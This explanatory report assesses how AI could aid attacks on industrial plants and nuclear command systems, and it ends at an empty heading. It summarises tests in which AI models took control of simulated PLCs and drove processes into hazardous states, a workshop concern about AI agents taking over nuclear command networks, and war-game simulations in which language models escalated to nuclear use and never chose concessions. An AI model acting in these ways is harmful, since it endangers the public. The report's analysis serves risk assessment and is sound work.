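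Deliberate damage usually takes more understanding. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes the security company Kaspersky's review of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Few of the attacks reached machinery, and those that did differed in whether the attacker knew how to break it. One intruder who did know destroyed the compressors of an Israeli food producer. *PLCBench* suggests that AI could supply some of this knowledge for simple processes. No published test has required a model to break a pump or turbine, let alone to do it slowly and secretly, as Stuxnet's makers did with centrifuges.

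### Which stages each study reached

The table includes the August 2026 warning by NSA, CISA and other agencies because it concerns real equipment. The agencies say that people, not an AI acting alone, used AI-written tools to read and write data on the PLCs.

| Study or case | Planning | Entry | Control | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabin on Frenos | Up to about 90% of attempts, with target information supplied | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
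| Dragos on Monterrey | Yes, with a human intruder | Reached the gateway, then failed | No | No |
| AISI on Cooling Tower | Yes | Yes, from access given in advance | Yes, in simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts | No real equipment |
| Help Net Security on Booz Allen | Yes | Yes | Yes, with human approval of physical actions | None reported |
| Keppler and colleagues | Goals supplied | Given in advance | Yes, of simulated devices | Not tested |
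| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Given in advance | Relevant change in 137 of 240 runs | Simulated hazard in 75 runs, no equipment at risk |
| Forescout | With expert help | Given in advance | Yes, with expert help | One PLC disabled by accident |
| NSA, CISA and other agencies | By people using AI | Yes, mostly exposed devices | Some data read and written | None reported |

Booz Allen's testbed is the only physical one in which AI models went from the perimeter to moving equipment, but failure rates for those attempts are missing. Multiplying success rates from different studies, such as AISI's 30% and GPT-5.5's 79% in *PLCBench*, would be the wrong way to fill this gap because the models, targets and starting points were all different. A model that can get through a well-defended office network is also probably better than average at every later step, so the success rates are probably not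 independent.

### How hard were the targets?

AISI gave the models network access at the start. The ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI said in July 2026 that this was still true. It is building harder ranges with active defences, and says its results do not show how models would perform against well-defended systems.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately left their PLCs open to changes and had no operator watching the process, so they could not measure whether a person would have stepped in before the 30 seconds were up. Of the 115 runs that produced a brief abnormal state, 40 never reached the lasting one, so an early alarm might sometimes go off before an attack succeeds. But a 30-second warning helps only if a safety system acts on it or someone is already in the room.

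The lack of defenders in these tests matters more for some plants than for others. Some of the water utilities that intruders attacked in July 2026 had exposed PLCs and few staff, and were not much better protected than the PLCs in *PLCBench*. A large refinery or nuclear power station would have separate safety systems, guarded connections between networks and staff on duty all night, and existing tests provide very little evidence about how an AI would get past them.

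Laboratory tests can also make an attack look easier than it is. Thapa and colleagues point out that much AI security research assumes a controlled test environment, while operators work with old equipment and processes that run continuously. *PLCBench* restored every PLC to a known state before each run. A real intruder has to start from whatever state the plant is in, and each failed attempt may change that state or alert someone.

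The people who ran the tests did part of an attacker's job by choosing the target, setting the goal and paying for the computing. The results measure what a model could do if a person told it to attack a plant, or if it came to have that goal in some other way. None of them shows a model deciding on its own to attack one.

### Who benefits from the findings?

Frenos, Booz Allen, Forescout and Dragos all sell security products or services, and alarming results help them find customers. Booz Allen, for example, sells defences against AI attackers. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports the company's claim that these defences cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in testing. The company was testing its own product against attacks it had arranged, although the claim may well be true.

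Dragos also has a commercial interest, although its conclusion sounds calmer. It warns against hype about autonomous attacks, but also says that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough and that utilities need to monitor their industrial networks. Dragos sells monitoring software, which the August warning by the NSA and other agencies lists among several suitable products.

These interests are no reason to dismiss the results. Forescout described at length how much help Claude needed and how it ruined the device. A company that only wanted to frighten people would not have published that. The interests are a bigger problem when a company leaves out details that others need to check its work, as Frenos did by not naming the models.

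The studies by AISI and by university researchers carry more weight for this reason, and their findings are similar. The models they tested showed substantial ability to operate industrial controls, though this ability varied widely between models. Zhou and colleagues intend to release their test framework so that others can repeat the work, but will withhold the successful attacks. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced Stormbreaker, a public testbed for evaluating AI models in power systems and other industrial environments.

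### Does AI only make attackers faster?

Writing in May 2026 about the January intrusion in Monterrey, Dragos argues that the AI used well-known methods and stood out mainly for its speed. Dragos says current models add no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but they do make industrial equipment more visible to intruders who are already in an office network.

Much of the later evidence supports this. In Booz Allen's laboratory, the models mostly used the devices' own functions and factory passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. Forescout's test began with an attack that people had written. The NSA and its partner agencies describe attackers who use public information to exploit known weaknesses. There is one possible exception. While looking for the known flaw in the PLC in Forescout's test, Claude pointed to what may be a different, previously unknown one. The researchers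 set it aside for a separate investigation.

*PLCBench* fits less well with the idea that AI only makes attacks faster. GPT-5.5 did none of the plant-specific preparation and testing that Assante and Lee expected of an attacker. In its successful runs, it typically took 38 actions to learn how an unfamiliar PLC worked and drive the process into the hazardous state. Zhou and colleagues conclude that capable AI agents can now learn during an attack much of what attackers used to need to know about a target beforehand.

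According to Dragos, the Monterrey intruder showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and Claude supplied the knowledge needed to recognise an industrial target. The technique is not new, since an experienced control engineer could presumably have done the same, but few attackers have that expertise. Dragos expects the skill an attacker needs to fall further as models improve.

So Dragos seems to be right about the methods, but the change involves more than speed. If a model can now do in an afternoon what took a team of specialists several weeks, people who could never have hired that team can attempt the same job, and at many sites at once. This matters most for small utilities, which have so far been protected partly because nobody with the necessary skills thought they were worth the time.

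Dragos's judgement may also soon be out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate is based on office computing rather than industrial equipment, and AISI does not treat it as a forecast. Still, within about a month and without a new model release, Mythos Preview went from getting stuck in the IT part of the Cooling Tower range to finishing the whole range.

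Defenders can use the same speed. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used AI to repeatedly attack a simulated water treatment plant and find its weak points. PNNL (2026) reports that reconstructing an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, when it would usually have taken weeks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* identifies the model as Claude. Defenders still have to fix the weaknesses they find, which is slow on old equipment in a plant that cannot easily stop.

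## Could an intruder launch a nuclear weapon through a network?

An intruder almost certainly could not launch an American nuclear weapon just by breaking into a network. The intruder would need secret codes and would probably have to convince several people that a forged order was genuine. Blocking a real launch order, or misleading the people who give one, is much harder to rule out. The launch systems are not literally "air-gapped", although people often claim they are. Most of the evidence is American, because the United States publishes far more about its procedures than other nuclear states do.

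Nuclear weapons must always work when the right person orders their use, and never otherwise. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) notes that these aims conflict, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "always/never" dilemma. For example, an extra lock that keeps an intruder out may also delay the president. The United States pursues both aims through its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems that detect attack, convey decisions and transmit orders to nuclear forces.

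### From warning to launch

The sequence usually starts when satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines, almost as soon as it takes off. Ground stations pass the data to three military command centres. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study based on official documents and interviews with former officials, teams at the centres then judge how likely it is that the attack is real, and radars can confirm the missiles about ten minutes after launch. People make this judgement, but everything they know about the missiles reaches them over networks. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a public Department of Defense handbook, describes one safeguard. The military compares two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so a fault in one kind of sensor should not be enough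 to confirm an attack.

If the warning looks credible, officers add increasingly senior people to a conference call, eventually including the president. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he doesn't need anyone's agreement. According to estimates reported by the Congressional Research Service, he would have less than ten minutes to decide if he wanted to retaliate before the missiles landed. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase containing communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. A human makes the decision using options in a book, but the conference call depends on communications links that an intruder might try to cut.

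The president proves his identity to the command centre with a code on a plastic card known as the "biscuit". The code confirms who is giving the order but does not launch anything itself. Borja (2020) reports in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force* that this code allegedly exists only in physical form. If so, an intruder who copied every file in the White House would not find it, and an AI imitation of the president's voice would not be enough to pass as him.

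The Pentagon's command centre then turns the president's choice into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long. The message contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove it is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. The centre can send it within about a minute. It has to travel over networks because it must reach submarines, bombers and missile fields thousands of miles apart.

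The crews that receive the message take a card from a locked safe and compare its codes with those in the message. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each. The officers enter the number of the strike plan into their launch computers, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the set time. Two crews are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three refuse. On a submarine, the captain and his executive officer take a key from a safe, and a launch reportedly needs four people. Neither kind of missile can be recalled after launch, and Knight-Boyle writes that land-based missiles could leave as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about 15.

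Lin points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that no country is known to have a button that directly ignites its missiles' engines. A leader's decision always passes down a human chain of command. But the last link in the American chain, from the underground crew to the missile, is electronic. The military can also use this link from an aircraft, which can launch land-based missiles if the underground control centres are out of action.

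An intruder who wanted a launch would therefore have to either forge an order that the crews accepted or bypass the crews and send the missiles a command directly. Either method would require valid codes.

### Two people and several locks

The two-person rule applies well beyond the launch crews. *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the Department of Defense handbook, explains that whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, at least two screened people must be present, each able to recognise if the other does something wrong. The James Martin Center calls the rule common throughout the chain of command. It adds that in most or all nuclear states, the people able to carry out an order to use nuclear weapons are much further down that chain than those with the authority to give it.

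This protects well against a rogue officer or an intruder who has stolen one person's password. It protects less well against a convincing forgery, because both officers read the same message and check it against the same kind of card, so the forgery can fool them both.

The weapons also have their own locks. *Security Engineering*, a textbook whose chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* is available online from O'Reilly, reports that before the locks existed, American visitors to airfields in Germany and Turkey found allied planes ready to take off with foreign pilots and working American nuclear weapons on board. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle, who said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission.

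A permissive action link (PAL) is a more reliable safeguard. It is a coded lock, in or attached to the weapon system, that prevents arming or launch until somebody enters the right code. Crews of land-based missiles, submarine missiles and strategic bombers all need a code from outside, which arrives with the launch order. The Air Force also changes the launch codes across its whole missile force once a year, so an old code is of little use to a thief. Alston (2011), in *A Report from the Alert Force*, called this change the most challenging of the Air Force's peacetime operations.

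The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes PALs as delaying someone who deliberately tries to set off a weapon without authority. The locks are not meant to hold out forever. Some weapons also have systems that can disable them. One lets staff deliberately ruin essential parts, and another destroys those parts automatically if it detects tampering.

Further devices keep a warhead from exploding outside the conditions of real use. A barrier separates the parts that cause the explosion from any source of electricity. Current safety rules require two independent switches, called stronglinks, that let the right signals through this barrier. One lets signals through only after it receives a particular pattern of electrical pulses. A person has to enter this pattern to show that the use is intended, and the weapon itself cannot store it. The other lets signals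 through only when sensors detect the motion of a real flight, such as a missile's acceleration. Other parts, called weaklinks, are designed to fail early in a fire or crash, which leaves the warhead unable to explode.

So even a perfectly forged command could not make a warhead explode in its silo, because its flight sensor would detect that it had not flown. The sensor gives no protection after launch, however, because an unauthorised missile accelerates the same way as an authorised one. Preventing a detonation then depends entirely on the codes and the intent signal.

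The handbook limits the chance that a weapon will explode by accident before it receives the proper signals to one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in a crash or similar accident. These limits cover lightning, fire and faulty parts. They don't measure how likely a deliberate attack is to succeed, because someone who has stolen the right pattern of pulses can produce it every time, while lightning will almost never produce it. The handbook also says that not every weapon has every control feature, but it doesn't list which features each weapon lacks.

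### Old equipment and floppy disks

The case for isolation rests mostly on the age of the equipment. Until 2019, part of the system for sending a president's launch order still used eight-inch floppy disks, a format from the 1970s. An intruder cannot remotely reach a disk stored in a drawer, and very few people have experience writing software for such machines. In 2018 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, said the whole of NC3 was three decades old. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) reports that participants at a workshop thought much of it was still too old to run modern AI.

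The handbook states that older NC3 had "minimal vulnerability to cyber effects" because it was isolated from the global internet. Knight-Boyle makes the same point but cites the handbook for it, so the two sources amount to one official statement. The statement is probably broadly right, since the handbook was written with access to the facts and the statement appears in a passage that warns of growing risk.

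Old equipment offers less protection than it seems to. The military replaced the floppy disks with solid-state storage seven years ago, so arguments that rely on them are out of date. A floppy disk can also carry malicious software into an isolated network, as USB sticks have done elsewhere. The old system was probably protected because so few outsiders knew how it worked.

### Why "air-gapped" is the wrong word

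NC3 cannot be air-gapped as a whole, because its purpose is to carry information between distant places, including data from satellites to officers in Colorado and orders from the president to submarines at sea. The Department of Defense lists NC3's parts as including secure and non-secure phone lines, undersea cables, aircraft that relay messages, and military and commercial satellites. Isolation from the internet offers real protection, but less than an air gap would, and some parts of NC3 may be better isolated than others.

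The boundary of NC3 is also hard to define. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general, writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of other military networks, sensors and platforms feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop counted more than 200 separate programmes across NC3. No single description can be accurate for all of them. A launch officer may be right that his console has no internet connection, while an intelligence network that informs the president has several.

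The handbook describes a "thin line" inside this larger system, a smaller set of links that connect the president to his commanders and must keep working through a nuclear attack. Defenders can concentrate on these links, and an intruder in an outlying military network would still be far from reaching them. The large number of systems therefore helps an intruder mislead or delay people more than it helps one fire a missile.

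### The night 50 missiles went silent

Just before 2 a.m. on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong* quotes an officer who called for support and said the crew had no idea what was happening. The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem.

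According to officials, the control centres take turns signalling the missiles to check their condition, and the outage occurred because one centre signalled out of turn. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people all talking on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported that officials saw no sign of hacking and ruled out an accidental launch. Cronk's *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (2010) reported that security forces checked all 50 sites by camera and then in person, which took several hours. A crew aboard an aircraft could still have launched the missiles if the president had ordered it.

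Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, accepted that the cause was innocent and blamed a wrongly installed circuit card. But in a 2017 essay, republished by Gulf News as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, he objected to officials treating this as reassuring. For most of an hour, the crews could neither have fired the missiles nor seen whether somebody else was trying to. The aircraft solves only the first problem. Blair also wrote that the missiles fire when they receive a short stream of computer code, wherever it comes from. This fits Borja's description, in which a launch takes many separate codes and the crews do not hold them all. Together, these accounts mean that the secrecy of the codes matters more than the identity of the sender.

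President Obama ordered a wider search for weaknesses. According to Blair, who cites officials involved, investigators found that the missile silos had internet connections through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair. This finding casts doubt on the handbook's claim of isolation. Blair implies that the government fixed the fault, so the claim may have been accurate when the handbook came out a decade later. But the weakness had gone unnoticed for years, and during that time the people in charge would presumably have called those missiles isolated too.

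Blair's other case comes closer to a launch. In the mid-1990s, he wrote, the Pentagon discovered a security flaw that could have let outsiders take control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine, which sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not accept an unexpected launch order without confirming it through a second source. Blair learned this from interviews with military officials and cited no document. If he was right, the Navy evidently did not want to rely on the codes alone. The flaw was a serious weakness but not a near-launch, because an intruder who controlled the transmitter would still have needed a message that passed the crew's checks.

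### What the reviews found

Obama's review was code-named "Red Domino", and its conclusions remain secret. Borja summarises what is public about later reviews. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that nobody had yet carried out a full cyber inspection of the nuclear arsenal beyond the land-based missiles. In 2017 the board called for an immediate programme to certify nuclear forces and NC3 against remote attacks, corrupted supplies, insiders and physical sabotage. The 2013 report found that the government had not looked thoroughly enough to know whether an intruder could launch a weapon, which is a reason to be more careful about confident official statements from before that date.

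A 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that testers with fairly simple tools had taken control of some new American weapons, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications, and had gone largely unnoticed. The auditors confirmed that nuclear weapon systems were among those they studied but did not say which, or whether the testers got into any of them.

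*Hacking the Bomb* (2018), by the British scholar Andrew Futter, distinguishes attacks that would enable nuclear use from those that would disable weapons. Most of the public evidence is about disabling. The guidance fault Blair described would have kept missiles in their silos, and the Wyoming glitch did keep them there for a while. Disabling a missile is easier than launching one because an intruder only has to break one thing the launch needs, while a launch requires every code and check to succeed. States also have a motive to disable an enemy's missiles, and Blair wrote his essay partly to warn the United States against trying this on North Korea.

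A disabled missile harms nobody directly, but it could still be dangerous. A government that suspects its missiles will not work may want to fire them sooner in a crisis, or may mistake a technical fault for the start of an attack.

Two policy studies from the same year looked at the whole system. Chatham House's *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons* warned that false data could distort leaders' decisions, with potentially devastating consequences. For the other, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, brought together civilian and military experts from several countries, who concluded that cyber threats increase the risk of both unauthorised use and false warnings. Both studies are informed judgements about what could go wrong, and neither tested any equipment. The Chatham House study also cites Blair's essay, so it isn't entirely independent of that essay as evidence.

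### What modernisation changes

The United States is now replacing much of this equipment, at a cost of about $79 billion for NC3 alone. The handbook predicts that cyber risks will grow faster as systems move to internet protocols, the common rules by which computers exchange data. A network can use these protocols without being connected to the internet. But attackers know the protocols well, and AI models have been trained on a great deal of public writing about them. Standard protocols could therefore make NC3 easier for AI to attack, as a common interface did with industrial controllers in the laboratory. Nobody outside government has tested whether this is true of NC3.

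New equipment can also be safer, because it can encrypt messages better and record network activity, so that an intruder leaves traces. Borja argues that the best time to add such protection is during design, because engineers introduce most errors then but find them much later, when they cost more to fix. A faulty microchip may be impossible to repair completely once it is inside thousands of devices. Blair worries that somebody could tamper with hardware and software before it reaches a missile, since the military buys much of it from commercial companies.

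When technicians work on a land-based missile, they put extra pins or switches in place that physically prevent a launch. The military chooses not to leave these on permanently. Borja notes that doing so would make the missiles safer, but a team would then have to visit each silo before the missile could fire. An intruder could not remove a steel pin through a network. However, the president could no longer launch these missiles within minutes, an option American planners have wanted since the Cold War. Part of the remaining risk of a remote launch therefore comes from keeping that option. Blair thought the option was worth giving up and wanted both American and Russian missiles taken off high alert.

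AI could help an intruder search old software for flaws or quickly study a system after getting in, but it would not help the intruder read a card in a safe or turn a key. An AI system acting on its own would face the same obstacle and would probably need an insider who shares a password or plugs in an infected drive, knowingly or not. Blair also considered insiders the more dangerous case. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried about AI agents taking over parts of NC3, and suggested air gaps between systems to keep an agent from spreading. Another possibility raised at the workshop was that an agent might take over and prevent a launch.

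The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for regular, independent safety reviews in every nuclear state. It argues that earlier reviews could assume systems mostly behave as designed, but that this assumption may not hold once AI is part of them.

### Other nuclear states

Most public discussion of who can order a nuclear strike has been about the American president, and Wellerstein (2020) argues that it needs a global perspective. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and their physical controls differ a good deal. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that all of them now try to build in technical features that prevent unauthorised use but allow authorised use. Outsiders can rarely check whether a country has succeeded.

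Unlike American submarines, British submarines reportedly need no code from shore to fire their missiles, so that a crew could still act if an attack had destroyed the government. An intruder would therefore have no such code to steal, but no lock controlled from outside would stop a crew that was deceived by a false order or decided to act alone.

China, India and Pakistan are widely thought to have kept many of their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. This protects against a network intruder better than a password does, because people have to fetch the warhead and fit it. The protection weakens as these countries put more weapons on submarines or on missiles that are ready to fire, because those warheads must already be in place.

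Political control also differs between countries. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says China's "Chairman Responsibility System" governs the authority to command or launch nuclear weapons, and argues that authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to hand such decisions to anyone else. That may well be true, but it reveals little about the locks on the weapons. Russia has a backup system for retaliation, known as Perimeter or "Dead Hand", which raises separate questions about automation. Shanahan writes that in some nuclear states the line between nuclear and ordinary military networks is even more blurred than in the United States. If so, an intruder in an ordinary network there might start closer to the nuclear forces.

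It would therefore be a mistake to treat the American safeguards as typical. The United States publishes a handbook about its safeguards, but an intruder looking for an easy target could choose another country.

### How much can outsiders judge?

Borja admits that people without access to secret information can't identify specific flaws in the system. Such findings would also date quickly, since the military may fix a flaw as soon as someone discovers it. She looks instead at priorities, such as whether the missile force puts readiness ahead of safety when the two conflict. Outsiders can judge these priorities reasonably well because they show in the budgets, doctrine and procedures that the government publishes.

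They can also judge the structure, in which people rather than software turn the keys and a warhead has to detect a real flight before it can explode. Former officers have described the launch procedure consistently for decades, and a false account would be hard to keep up for so long. This structure is the best reason to think that a remote launch is very unlikely.

Outsiders can't quantify the risk. Officials know more, but they have an interest in making the deterrent look reliable and can't publish a weakness without helping an enemy. Blair wanted to abolish the weapons, so he had an interest in making them look unsafe. In 2010 he and the officials agreed that the 45-minute incident was an accident but disagreed about whether it was alarming. Blair himself answered "we don't know" when he asked whether a foreign agent could launch one country's missiles against another.

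The lack of any known unauthorised launch is encouraging, but few people may have seriously tried, and governments would probably keep a failed attempt secret. Independent reviewers with security clearance could assess the risk much better than outsiders. Even a short public statement of what they had inspected, with no findings, would show whether the gap in assessment that the Defense Science Board reported in 2013 still exists.

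## Could AI bring about nuclear use without launching anything itself?

AI could make nuclear use more likely without sending a launch order. It could show leaders false signs of an attack, cut them off from each other, give them bad advice or leave them too little time to think. In each case a person would still give the order, so the codes, keys and locks that keep intruders out would not help. A government could also give a machine the authority to launch. None has publicly done so, although the Soviet Union went part of the way.

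These routes matter most when leaders already fear nuclear war. Lin bases one scenario on the view that a nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional war than to start without one.

### What Petrov checked

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a report on an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, puts the number at five and says they appeared to be 20 minutes from Soviet territory. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. According to War on the Rocks, he doubted it because the warning radars had not picked up the missiles and there were suspiciously few of them. An attack meant to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate would have needed far more.

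According to War on the Rocks, Petrov then reported a malfunction. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, write that he decided not to report the warning up the chain of command. Both can be true, since reporting a malfunction is not reporting an attack. How close the world came to war is uncertain. Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz say only that the superiors could have. The superiors might have noticed the missing radar tracks too.

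Petrov compared the warning with things the satellite system did not take into account. Engineers could have programmed either check. The American system already compares infrared and radar data, and a rule that five missiles are too few for a surprise attack is easy to write. But somebody would have had to think of that rule in advance, whereas Petrov could ask that night what an attacker would be trying to achieve. The rule would also be dangerous if a real attack ever began with a few missiles.

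### False and manipulated warnings

A machine can assign a high probability to something false. On 5 October 1960, according to Orlando, a new radar station in Greenland reported a 99.9% probability of a Soviet missile attack to the North American air defence command. The radar signals had bounced off the moon as it rose over Norway. The station corrected the error before anyone informed the president.

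In November 1979, a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and caused another false alarm. Lin argues that an AI built to combine all the sensor data would almost certainly have called this a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Recognising the mistake required information from beyond the sensors. An AI could in principle use such information too, for example by checking the training schedule or diplomatic traffic. Lin's argument therefore applies mainly to an AI that receives only sensor data, which is the kind a military would probably try first.

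AI could also prevent false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Other systems could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect when a sensor starts to produce unusual readings. Detecting sensor problems might help a lot, since technical faults caused several past false alarms. But Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is easier than knowing what it means, which requires understanding the political and military situation.

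Developers also have very little to train such a system on. No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another nuclear state, so every warning of such an attack has been false. An AI that learned only from this record could get a perfect score by dismissing every alarm, and it would then dismiss a real attack too. Developers therefore have to add simulated attacks, which are based on what their designers expect an attack to look like.

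Someone could also create a false warning on purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the fear that a state or another group might hack an automated nuclear system to start a war between its enemies. To fake a missile attack on the United States convincingly, an intruder would have to make satellites and radars show the same attack, and keep their readings consistent while officers asked questions. That is much harder than putting false readings on a pump operator's screen. However, according to AI Frontiers, developers have found it very difficult to make AI systems robust against inputs designed to fool them, so an AI that merges the sensor data might be an easier target than the sensors themselves.

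Misleading leaders about the surrounding situation is far easier. According to AI Frontiers, deepfakes have already fooled heads of state, and American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. A fake video cannot confirm a missile launch, but one that seems to show that the other side has just bombed a city or mobilised its troops might affect how a leader interprets an ambiguous warning.

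### Losing contact in a crisis

A commander who loses contact with his forces or his government has to guess why. When crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles in 2010, they had time to find an innocent explanation because nobody was expecting a war. During a war, the same fault might look like the beginning of an attack.

Lin describes how an AI with no connection to nuclear weapons could lead to their use. In this scenario, a military authorizes an AI to attack satellites with conventional weapons because the satellites help the enemy aim conventional missiles. The enemy also uses some of them for its nuclear forces. The AI does what its owners wanted. The enemy loses the satellites within minutes and concludes, reasonably but wrongly, that somebody is trying to blind it before a nuclear strike.

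This is a thought experiment, but the American NC3 system does use ordinary military and commercial satellites. Human officers could also attack the wrong satellite, but an AI with authority to act would give them less opportunity to stop and consider what the enemy will think.

AI might help here too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February, mentions AI that reroutes messages when a link fails, and more resilient communications between governments in a crisis. A leader who can still phone the other side might learn that an attack on a satellite was not part of a larger attack.

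### Twenty-one simulated crises

The best-known evidence on bad advice comes from experiments in which AI models made the decisions themselves instead of advising anyone. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

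In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then privately chose its actual one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear moves had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more aggressive than intended, and the opponent could not tell when this had happened.

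News reports often gave the result as 95%, but the paper reports that figure for two different results. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of them. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the first result in its headline and the second in a quotation from Payne. Neither result means that the models chose nuclear weapons in 95% of their turns or that 95% of the games ended in all-out nuclear war.

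Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Twice, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and the accident rule escalated it to that level. The third time, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war.

Two other findings are more worrying than the 95%. First, eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. Second, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

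The game's rules help explain the aggression. In each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a large enough lead won the game. A model playing to win therefore had good reason to escalate. Real leaders may also gain by escalating, but they could lose their families, cities and political futures, and the game had no equivalent of these losses.

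The experiment had no human players, so it cannot show that people would have been more careful under the same rules. But Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He also says 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer versions would soon replace these models, which has since happened.

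### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. A model playing a leader in a game has to choose something every turn, and its choice takes effect at once. An adviser's recommendation goes to a person who can reject it, ask for another, consult somebody else or wait. That person also knows the crisis is real, whereas the model may treat it as a game.

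The simulations therefore do not show how often an AI adviser would lead to nuclear use, but they suggest possible flaws in its advice. An adviser that never suggests a concession gives its user fewer options, and a busy president may not notice the omission. An adviser that seems cautious in peacetime tests might also become aggressive when a question includes a deadline, as any question about incoming missiles would. A government could check for both problems before relying on such a system.

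The effect of a bad recommendation depends on how people treat it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much and stop questioning its conclusions. A future officer in Petrov's position who had this bias might simply accept the warning. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are unlikely to show the same bias, because they are confident in their own judgement and would not follow a machine's advice against it. That seems plausible when a president knows the advice comes from a machine, but less so when an analyst prepares an intelligence summary with AI and it reaches the president under the analyst's name.

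AI could also affect the decision long before a crisis. The president chooses from prepared strike options, and both Lin and the Federation of American Scientists list drafting military plans among the possible uses of AI. This is safer than using AI for advice during an attack, because planners have months to find errors in a plan. But if they miss one, a president with only a few minutes to decide cannot recheck the plan.

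The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is bringing AI into "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict an enemy's launch and disable the weapons beforehand. A false prediction could lead one country to attack another's nuclear forces. Because no missile would have taken off, there would be no radar track or heat signature to check the prediction against.

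It is hard to say how far any of this has gone. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear uses of AI were clearly a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence and office work. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. But nuclear decisions depend partly on intelligence analysis, and Lin writes that the public does not know how any country uses AI for any specific task in nuclear command and control.

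### Less time to decide

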